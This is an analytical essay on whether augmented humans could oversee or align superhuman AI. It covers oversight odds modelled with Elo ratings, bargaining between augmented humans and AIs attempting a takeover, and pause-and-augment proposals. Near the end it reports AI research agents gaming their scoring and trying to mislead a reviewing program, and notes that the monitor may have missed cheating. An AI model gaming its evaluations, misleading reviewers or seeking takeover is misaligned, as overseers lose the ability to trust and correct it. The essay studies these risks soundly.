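Ana's brother might still be unsafe even if the augmented humans and the AIs deterred each other. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a rough balance of power partly by dividing up Poland, which ceased to exist as a state in 1795. A century later, Siam lost territory but kept its independence, partly because Britain and France each wanted a buffer between their colonies. A balance of power protects a weaker party when the stronger ones would rather leave it alone than divide it. For the balance to protect her brother, Ana would have to care what happened to him, or at least gain something from his safety.

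### What a gap in skill costs an overseer

An overseer can be useful without being the AI's equal, because checking work is often easier than doing it. Chess players use Elo ratings to estimate how much a gap in skill matters. If one player's rating is *d* points below another's, the weaker player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

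| Points behind | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 800 | 1% |
| 600 | 3% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 0 | 50% |

A weaker player who narrows a 400-point gap to 200 points more than doubles her score, so augmentation could help an overseer a great deal without bringing her level with the AI. But for someone who starts 800 points behind, the same 200-point improvement adds only about two percentage points. If the AI also improves by 200 points while the overseer is growing up or recovering from surgery, the gap stays the same.

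*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to games in which one language model supervised another. Oversight succeeded less often as the supervised model's lead in general ability grew. The benefit of a more capable overseer varied from task to task. In the paper's mathematical model, an overseer needs some minimum ability to be of any use. Above that level, each gain in general ability improves oversight by an amount that depends on the task, until further gains stop helping.

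Suppose Ana begins 400 points behind an AI and augmentation raises her general ability by 200 points. On a task where only half of that gain carries over to oversight, she would still be 300 points behind, and her expected score would be 15 per cent rather than the 24 per cent she would get if all of it carried over. All the players in the study were AI models, so we can't infer from it how much of a human's extra ability would carry over.

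The value of a 24 per cent chance of catching a harmful plan depends on how much harm one missed plan can do. Suppose an AI tries to steal money ten times, with the same independent chance of being caught each time, and its owners will shut it down the first time they catch it. If the overseer has a 9 per cent chance of catching each attempt, the AI has a 39 per cent chance of getting away with all ten, compared with 6 per cent if she has a 24 per cent chance. But if a single success would let the AI escape for good, an overseer with a 24 per cent chance of catching it would still have a 76 per cent chance of missing the first attempt.

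Someone would also have to oversee Ana, and the public may have trouble judging her work for the same reason that it has trouble judging the AI's. Engels and colleagues also study chains of oversight, in which a weaker party supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. The chain fails if any link fails. Suppose the public is 400 points behind the AI and Ana is halfway between them. The public would catch a harmful plan 9 per cent of the time by itself, while Ana would catch it 24 per cent of the time if she were honest. Relying on her is therefore better only if she is more than about 38 per cent likely to be honest, since 0.38 × 24 is roughly 9.

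Most people would probably meet that low standard. But if Ana were dishonest, she could help with the AI's harmful plans rather than just miss them. A BCI might make her honesty easier to check. The commenter who doubted that enhanced humans could keep pace suggested that American and Chinese leaders could use such devices to verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AI treaty. The public could ask Ana to take the same test, though somebody would have to make sure that neither she nor the AI had tampered with it.

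### Whose side they would take

With Ana augmented, the three parties are ordinary humans, augmented humans and AIs. Ana could side with the AIs without sharing any of their values, as she did when she owned shares in the company that ran the theorem-proving system. Augmented and ordinary humans might therefore not stick together, even though they are the same species and many of them are related.

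Suppose, using invented numbers, that augmented humans run the main data centres, so their choice of side affects who ends up in control. The losing side gets nothing. If they side with ordinary humans, people have a 40 per cent chance of staying in control, in which case the augmented humans would receive 30 per cent of the world's resources. If they help the AIs take over, the takeover has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, and the AIs have promised them 25 per cent.

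| Choice of the augmented humans | Chance of winning | Average share after winning | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand with ordinary humans | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Join AIs that keep their promise | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Join AIs with a 50% chance of keeping it | 90% | 12.5% | 11.25% |

Purely selfish augmented humans would join AIs they trusted. They would stay with ordinary humans if they thought the AIs were less than about 53 per cent likely to keep their promise. They would also stay if ordinary humans offered them 60 per cent of the resources instead of 30, which would raise their expected share to 24 per cent.

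Affection could have the same effect. Suppose the AIs would keep their promise to augmented humans but leave ordinary humans with nothing, while a failed takeover would leave ordinary humans with everything. If Ana values each unit of resources that ordinary humans receive at least about 0.58 times as much as a unit of her own, she does better by her own standards by staying with them. She would need to care about that much for several billion strangers as well as her brother.

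The AIs might not act as a single party either. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that one of them might do better by siding with humans. Three AIs splitting the future equally would get a third each, but humans could offer one of them 80 per cent for help against the other two. Finnveden accepted that his prediction wasn't certain but doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much.

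Thane Ruthenis's more basic objection is that unaugmented people can't make a real deal with a superintelligence because they can't enforce it or check that the AI will comply. If they asked the AI for tools to verify the agreement, it could give them faulty ones.

Someone as capable as Ana might be able to inspect those tools, which would make her valuable as humanity's negotiator. But if she could tell a real promise from a false one, she could also accept a private offer from the AIs more safely. An ordinary person might turn down such an offer simply because they couldn't trust it.

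In an interview summarised in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), the roboticist and AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a split between Cosmists, who want to build vastly superhuman machines that he calls artilects, and Terrans, who want to stop them. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2008) discusses a third group, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* calls this group Cyborgists.

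De Garis expects the Cyborgs to bring the conflict closer, although some of them hope to prevent it by having everybody become an artilect. He predicts that Terrans will see little difference between a heavily augmented human and a machine, so they will treat the Cyborgs as enemies. The Terrans will also know that their chance of winning shrinks as their opponents grow more capable, which gives them a reason to attack first.

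De Garis predicts that a war late this century will kill billions of people, but he bases that figure on extending a graph of deaths in major wars since Napoleon, which is very weak evidence. His point about Terran suspicion is more useful, because such suspicion could affect people who never meant to side with the machines. If ordinary humans excluded Ana from their institutions or threatened to destroy her implant, she could expect a smaller share from siding with them, and the AIs' offer would look better.

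### Who gets augmented

Ordinary humans would have better reason to be suspicious if only a few people could get the procedure. Buterin acknowledges that BCIs and later upgrades might give powerful people a further advantage. He replies that independent superintelligent AIs would make this problem worse, and that a gap between enhanced and unenhanced people already exists, since not everyone can use ChatGPT. He would like a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work instead of private companies. That could widen access to the software, which anyone can copy, but it would do less about the shortage of neurosurgeons.

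Benson-Tilsen describes two ways narrow access could go wrong. People who already want to do something most others object to might get hold of the technology and use it to escape regulation. Or the people with access might start out decent and begin to misbehave because nobody else can stop them. He thinks wide access would help keep wrongdoers in check, because the people who catch them would also become better at solving problems and are usually in the majority.

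This reply is persuasive for an offence like fraud. If augmentation doubles the skill of both fraudsters and auditors, the auditors are no worse off and may also have better laws to work with. It is less persuasive where one person can do enormous harm before anyone reacts. If five people in a hundred would misuse their new abilities, wide access leaves them outnumbered 19 to one but also gives all five the means to try. Buterin would deal with such people mainly by making everyone harder to hurt, which he calls "armor the sheep". Kokotajlo also prefers this where possible, but notes that societies deal with murder mostly by hunting down murderers, because it isn't feasible to give everyone body armour.

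Who gets access first also matters. If a thousand people had the procedure ten years before everyone else, they could use those years to write the rules for the rest. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for developing defensive and decentralised technologies that spread AI's power across society, and the same reasoning favours closing that ten-year gap.

A large number of augmented people might also be less of a counterweight than their number suggests. The columnist in Mint argues that whether a hybrid of human and machine benefits both sides will depend largely on who controls the interface. She worries that companies could mine brain data for advertising, or even use implants to manipulate people's intentions. Suppose a thousand overseers have implants that receive updates from the company whose AI they are inspecting. Their reports might all agree because the company had influenced them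 through the updates. An overseer whose abilities came from her genes would be harder for the company to influence, but she would need twenty years to grow up.

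## Whether augmented researchers could solve the alignment problem

An overseer who needs twenty years to grow up starts far behind an AI that already exists. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop companies from developing more capable AI, and then biologists to raise some people's intelligence beyond that of the best living scientists. Those people would have years or decades to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. If Ana were one of them, she would never have to match a superintelligence, but she would have to understand how to build one safely before it existed.

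Their argument runs:

1. The alignment problem has a solution, but today's researchers are very unlikely to find it on the first critical try.
2. People somewhat more capable than Einstein might find it, given enough time.
3. They will have enough time only if AI development stops first.
4. So humanity should stop AI development and invest heavily in augmentation.

The plan also relies on Yudkowsky and Soares's view that modestly augmented people would keep caring about others. They regard augmentation as the most promising of several ways to use a halt, but admit it might not work. They add on *If Anyone Builds It* that smarter people could reduce the danger without solving alignment. Ana, for example, might design a better treaty, or speed up medicine enough that people saw less reason to build a superintelligence to cure diseases.

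### Why AI development would have to stop

Yudkowsky and Soares write on If Anyone Builds It that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for staying alive in 2028 or 2032. Suppose today's AI helped biologists find a way to augment adults within a few years. Ana and her colleagues would have to make a superintelligence safe as well as make it work, while racing companies that only have to make it work. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect Ana's team to win, but they think a solution might become possible if many augmented researchers could work for a long time without rivals.

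Carlsmith describes the problem more generally in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Each AI developer has a "safety range", which extends up to the most capable systems it could build safely, and it has to keep the systems it builds within that range. He compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime, which represents safety research, and a weak torch for finding it, which represents risk evaluation. They can also stand still, which represents restraint. Augmented researchers might improve both safety research and risk evaluation, but developers would have to exercise restraint while they wait for those improvements.

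Carlsmith uses "enhanced human labor" to mean human work of much higher quality than any available now. He thinks brain emulation would be especially valuable because operators could speed up and copy the emulated workers. But if a copy lost the original person's motives, he would count it as an AI. He warns against relying on human motives alone, because history doesn't show that people usually turn down power when they can get it. A team about to build the first superintelligence might be able to take power.

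Dai also favours a pause combined with human enhancement, but wants time for more than alignment. Dai argues in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that some dangers would remain even if AIs never tried to take over, and that people may need several decades to deal with them. For example, deciding how to treat AI systems may require understanding consciousness. On this view, the augmented team would need philosophers as well as engineers.

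### The alchemists' mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares think the alignment problem is very hard and that today's researchers can't reliably tell whether they have solved it. They compare these researchers to alchemists. A nuclear physicist can turn lead into gold by changing the nuclei of lead atoms, but alchemists who felt close to success were nowhere near discovering this, and their confidence was no evidence that they understood metals. The two hope that people augmented to be one or two steps beyond Einstein would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. They would still make mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident.

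Greater intelligence may not be enough to solve the alignment problem if researchers lack good methods. Isaac Newton, one of the most intelligent people ever to have lived, spent decades on alchemy and wrote about a million words on it. Later chemists did better because they weighed their materials carefully, published their results and checked one another's experiments. Most of them were probably less able than Newton, so better methods made up for less ability.

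Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that chemists could try again after a failed experiment, whereas the decisive experiment with a superintelligence might kill everyone. Researchers would have to find the answer from much less evidence. Einstein did this with general relativity, which he worked out long before satellite clocks could confirm it. But in 1936 he and Nathan Rosen wrote a paper arguing that gravitational waves don't exist. A referee found an error in it, and Einstein reversed the conclusion before publishing. An augmented Ana might also need someone else to check her work.

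Other people would also need a reason to trust Ana if she said she had solved alignment. They could test her judgement on hard questions whose answers would be known later. If she was sure of 30 answers and got them all right, they could be about 95 per cent confident that her error rate was below 10 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it was below 1 per cent, she would need about 300 correct answers in a row. The test questions would also have to resemble alignment, and good ones would be hard to find because nobody can safely check whether a proposed solution to alignment works.

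### The case for more intelligence

Benson-Tilsen defends a broader claim, that making people smarter would reduce the danger from AI even if nobody controlled what they worked on. His November 2025 essay, published under the name tsvibt, uses the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006. Under this test, anyone who opposes both raising and lowering something should explain why its present level is best. Benson-Tilsen thinks making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger from AI. He also finds it implausible that today's level is exactly right, so he concludes that raising it would probably help.

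He doesn't claim this proves the point, and his first answer is open to question. If people had been somewhat less intelligent, they might have invented computers a century later and would now have more time to prepare for advanced AI. Even if greater intelligence helps in the long run, a small increase could speed up dangerous research before it made people careful enough to handle the results.

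Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes usually require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Developers can also build a dangerous AI by trial and error, because they can survive failed attempts and try again. They may get only one attempt to make the first superintelligence safe, so they would have to foresee problems rather than discover them by experiment. If intelligence mainly improves foresight, it should help safety more than AI development.

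More intelligent AI developers might also decide to stop. Benson-Tilsen points out that people who know about viruses feel immediate fear if someone approaches them with a needle just used on an HIV-positive person, even though they can't see the virus. A developer who understood the dangers of AI equally well might feel the same fear about the next training run. Benson-Tilsen admits that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs. A developer might also understand the danger perfectly and continue because he expects a more reckless rival to build the system if he doesn't.

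### Where the added talent would go

Augmentation could also speed up AI development, according to objections that Benson-Tilsen collected in January 2026 in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. If augmentation were open to everyone, augmented people would choose their own careers, and many would probably work on AI, which offers high pay, status and interesting puzzles. He was especially worried about theoretical research that needs difficult new ideas but only ordinary computers, because augmentation would greatly speed it up and regulators would struggle even to notice it.

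AI research may also benefit more from the extra talent than alignment research does. A new training method can work with many existing designs, so hundreds of teams can build on it. Alignment researchers often make progress by learning why a whole class of solutions fails, and a newcomer has to absorb many such lessons before doing anything useful. Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment therefore needs a few extremely able people, while AI research also benefits from many fairly able ones.

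Regulation might not speed up much either. Campaigners have to explain the danger to politicians, politicians have to negotiate, and the public needs time to get used to the idea. Most of this work is slow and doesn't depend on brilliant ideas, and nearly everyone doing it would be an unaugmented adult. If AI research accelerated and lawmaking didn't, researchers might move beyond what the law can control. This is also an answer to the reversal test, because there could be a reason to prefer today's level of intelligence if institutions have adapted to it. But it is mainly an argument against raising intelligence quickly, since institutions could adapt to a slower change.

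### A race between two problems

A simple model shows how much these differences matter. Suppose that at the present pace, researchers need 40 years to solve alignment and 20 years to build dangerous AI. Augmentation makes alignment research *a* times faster and AI research *c* times faster. Alignment comes first only if

40 ÷ *a* < 20 ÷ *c*, which means *a* > 2*c*

| Alignment research | AI research | Years to solve alignment | Years to dangerous AI |
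|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | Present speed | 40 | 20 |
| 2 times faster | 2 times faster | 20 | 10 |
| 3 times faster | 2 times faster | 13.3 | 10 |
| 4 times faster | 2 times faster | 10 | 10 |
| 5 times faster | 2 times faster | 8 | 10 |

Suppose that dangerous AI would arrive in 20 years, with alignment only half finished. If augmented researchers doubled the speed of both AI and alignment research, alignment would still be half finished when dangerous AI arrived, but politicians would have had 10 years to pass laws instead of 20. Benson-Tilsen lists this objection and adds that even people who want to build a safe superintelligence would probably have to advance AI research to do so.

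McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives a reason to expect augmentation to speed up alignment research more than AI development. He argues that developers could reach superintelligence by trial and error, while alignment may depend on foresight, planning and mathematical ability, which augmentation would improve. He also notes that safe technology can take much longer to develop than harmful technology. Physicists built a hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, but nobody yet generates electricity from controlled fusion.

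McAleese's argument works best for AI research that consists of running ever larger experiments. It works less well for the theoretical research that worries Benson-Tilsen, because that research also depends on foresight. Neither offers evidence that alignment research would speed up more than twice as much.

The model also assumes that augmentation starts immediately. If the first augmented researchers began work 25 years from now, dangerous AI would already have existed for five years, so they could not solve alignment before it arrived, however fast they worked. A complete halt to AI development would remove this problem. Ordinary researchers would do 25 of the 40 years' work before the augmented researchers joined them. If the pace then doubled, they would finish the remaining 15 years' work in 7.5 years and solve alignment in year 32.5 instead of year 40, though most of the benefit would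 come from the halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares would object that ordinary researchers aren't making steady progress towards a solution. If so, the 40 years of work would begin only when augmented researchers arrived. Working at double speed, they would finish in year 45. Without them, even a very long halt might not be enough. McAleese guessed that alignment would take about 50 years, but he assumed that research reduces a 50 per cent risk by one percentage point a year, the kind of steady progress that Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

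A partial halt would be riskier. Suppose a ban on large training runs slows AI research only to a quarter of its present speed, because theorists carry on with ordinary computers, which is the research inspectors find hardest to detect. If augmented people doubled the speed of this remaining research from year 25, dangerous AI would arrive in about year 52, after the augmented alignment researchers had finished in year 45. If they tripled it, dangerous AI would arrive in about year 43, and the plan could fail.

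### Millions of very intelligent people

Dai, a commenter, inferred that intelligence adds little to strategic judgement because so few very intelligent people work on AI risk. Ten years ago, most very intelligent people might never have thought about advanced AI, but that no longer explains why so few work on the problem. In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Dai notes that even the mathematician Terence Tao isn't trying to reduce the danger. If Dai is right, augmentation could create harder strategic problems without making people much better at solving them.

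Dai first estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145. Another commenter pointed out that this estimate applied the average IQ of rich countries to the whole world, and later estimates in the discussion ranged from about one million to 7.5 million. The correction doesn't weaken Dai's argument much, because even if there are only one million such people, very few of them work on AI risk.

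But intelligence could make people more likely to work on AI risk even if only a small share of very intelligent people do. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people work on AI risk, and 1,000 of them are among 6 million people with an IQ above 145. One in 6,000 of the very intelligent would then work on the problem, compared with about one in 900,000 of everyone else. Intelligence might explain much of that difference, although employers in the field probably also select for it.

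The same numbers would still weaken the case for augmentation open to everyone, because at a rate of one in 6,000, augmenting 60,000 children would produce only ten people who worked on AI risk. Yudkowsky and Soares would do better to recruit researchers who already cared about the problem. But they would still depend on the strategic judgement of unaugmented people, because governments would have to agree to the halt before any augmented researchers were ready to advise them.

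Benson-Tilsen called Dai's question a good one and was still thinking it through. He expected to conclude that augmentation was still very valuable, but that people should also find ways to improve other traits, for instance through good parenting, and create a healthier intellectual culture for augmented children to grow up in. He had argued in his earlier essay that greater intelligence should help with judgement and wisdom because they are also difficult mental tasks, but Dai's evidence suggests that it may not help enough.

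### Giving the work to AI

Many AI researchers prefer the faster plan of having AI systems do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human scientists can't would already be capable enough to be dangerous. Recent experiments have tested AI systems on easier parts of the problem.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten known faults in language models, including deception and flattering users by agreeing with them. For each fault, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct a much smaller model. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and submitted it for scoring. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between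 the model's original score and a perfect score each method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 60 to 90 out of 100 would close 75 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The gains also appeared on tests the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

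Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

The most striking comparison overstates the agents' advantage over humans. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, against 20 per cent for the humans. But the agents' figure comes from the best methods they found in long searches, while the humans' figure is the average of six proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20 per cent. The agents also tested and revised their ideas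 about 150 times, which the humans had no chance to do.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't received most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. This is evidence that a weaker AI can help align a slightly stronger one, at least for faults that people already know how to measure.

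Such work resembles an alternative to augmentation that McAleese suggested in 2022. He doubted that augmented researchers would be ready in time, and proposed turning safety problems into concrete benchmarks so that ordinary researchers could make progress by trial and error. AI agents are very good at trial and error because they can try hundreds of ideas while a person tests a few, but they can't use it on faults that nobody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues also warn that some faults may appear only when an AI works for days, which would make each trial slow. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than AI's abilities, which would make *a* smaller than *c* in the model.

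A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported. But the monitor, like the agents, ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so it might have missed tricks that the agents didn't recognise as cheating.

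### Who could check the answer

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could also go badly wrong without any cheating. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future superintelligence. If people train an AI by approving or rejecting its research, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

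Combining results is hard too. Suppose ten AI-written papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 50 per cent chance of missing a serious danger. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten missed it would be about one in a thousand. But suppose all ten relied on the same assumption and would all miss the danger if it were false. If the assumption had a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten missed the danger would be at least one in ten. Papers written by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions that nobody has noticed.

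Physicists have recovered from shared mistakes. Many in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity persuaded them to abandon the idea. The mistake killed no one, so they could take decades to correct it. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if developers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

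Augmented people could help most by judging alignment research that AI systems produce quickly and cheaply. Ana might notice that ten papers all depended on the same weak assumption. Human reviewers would probably also find her mistakes more familiar than an AI's. But if her reasoning went too far beyond theirs, they would have to trust her conclusion much as they would an AI's.

Researchers could start testing this idea before anyone is augmented. Bowkis and colleagues suggest hiding errors in research papers and measuring how many a team of reviewers can find with help from AI. If the most capable reviewers found many more errors than other experts, that would support the hope that even greater ability would help. If all the reviewers missed the same errors, better methods of checking might help more than smarter reviewers. The experiment couldn't include mistakes that nobody yet knows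 how to recognise, which are the ones Yudkowsky and Soares most want augmented researchers to find.
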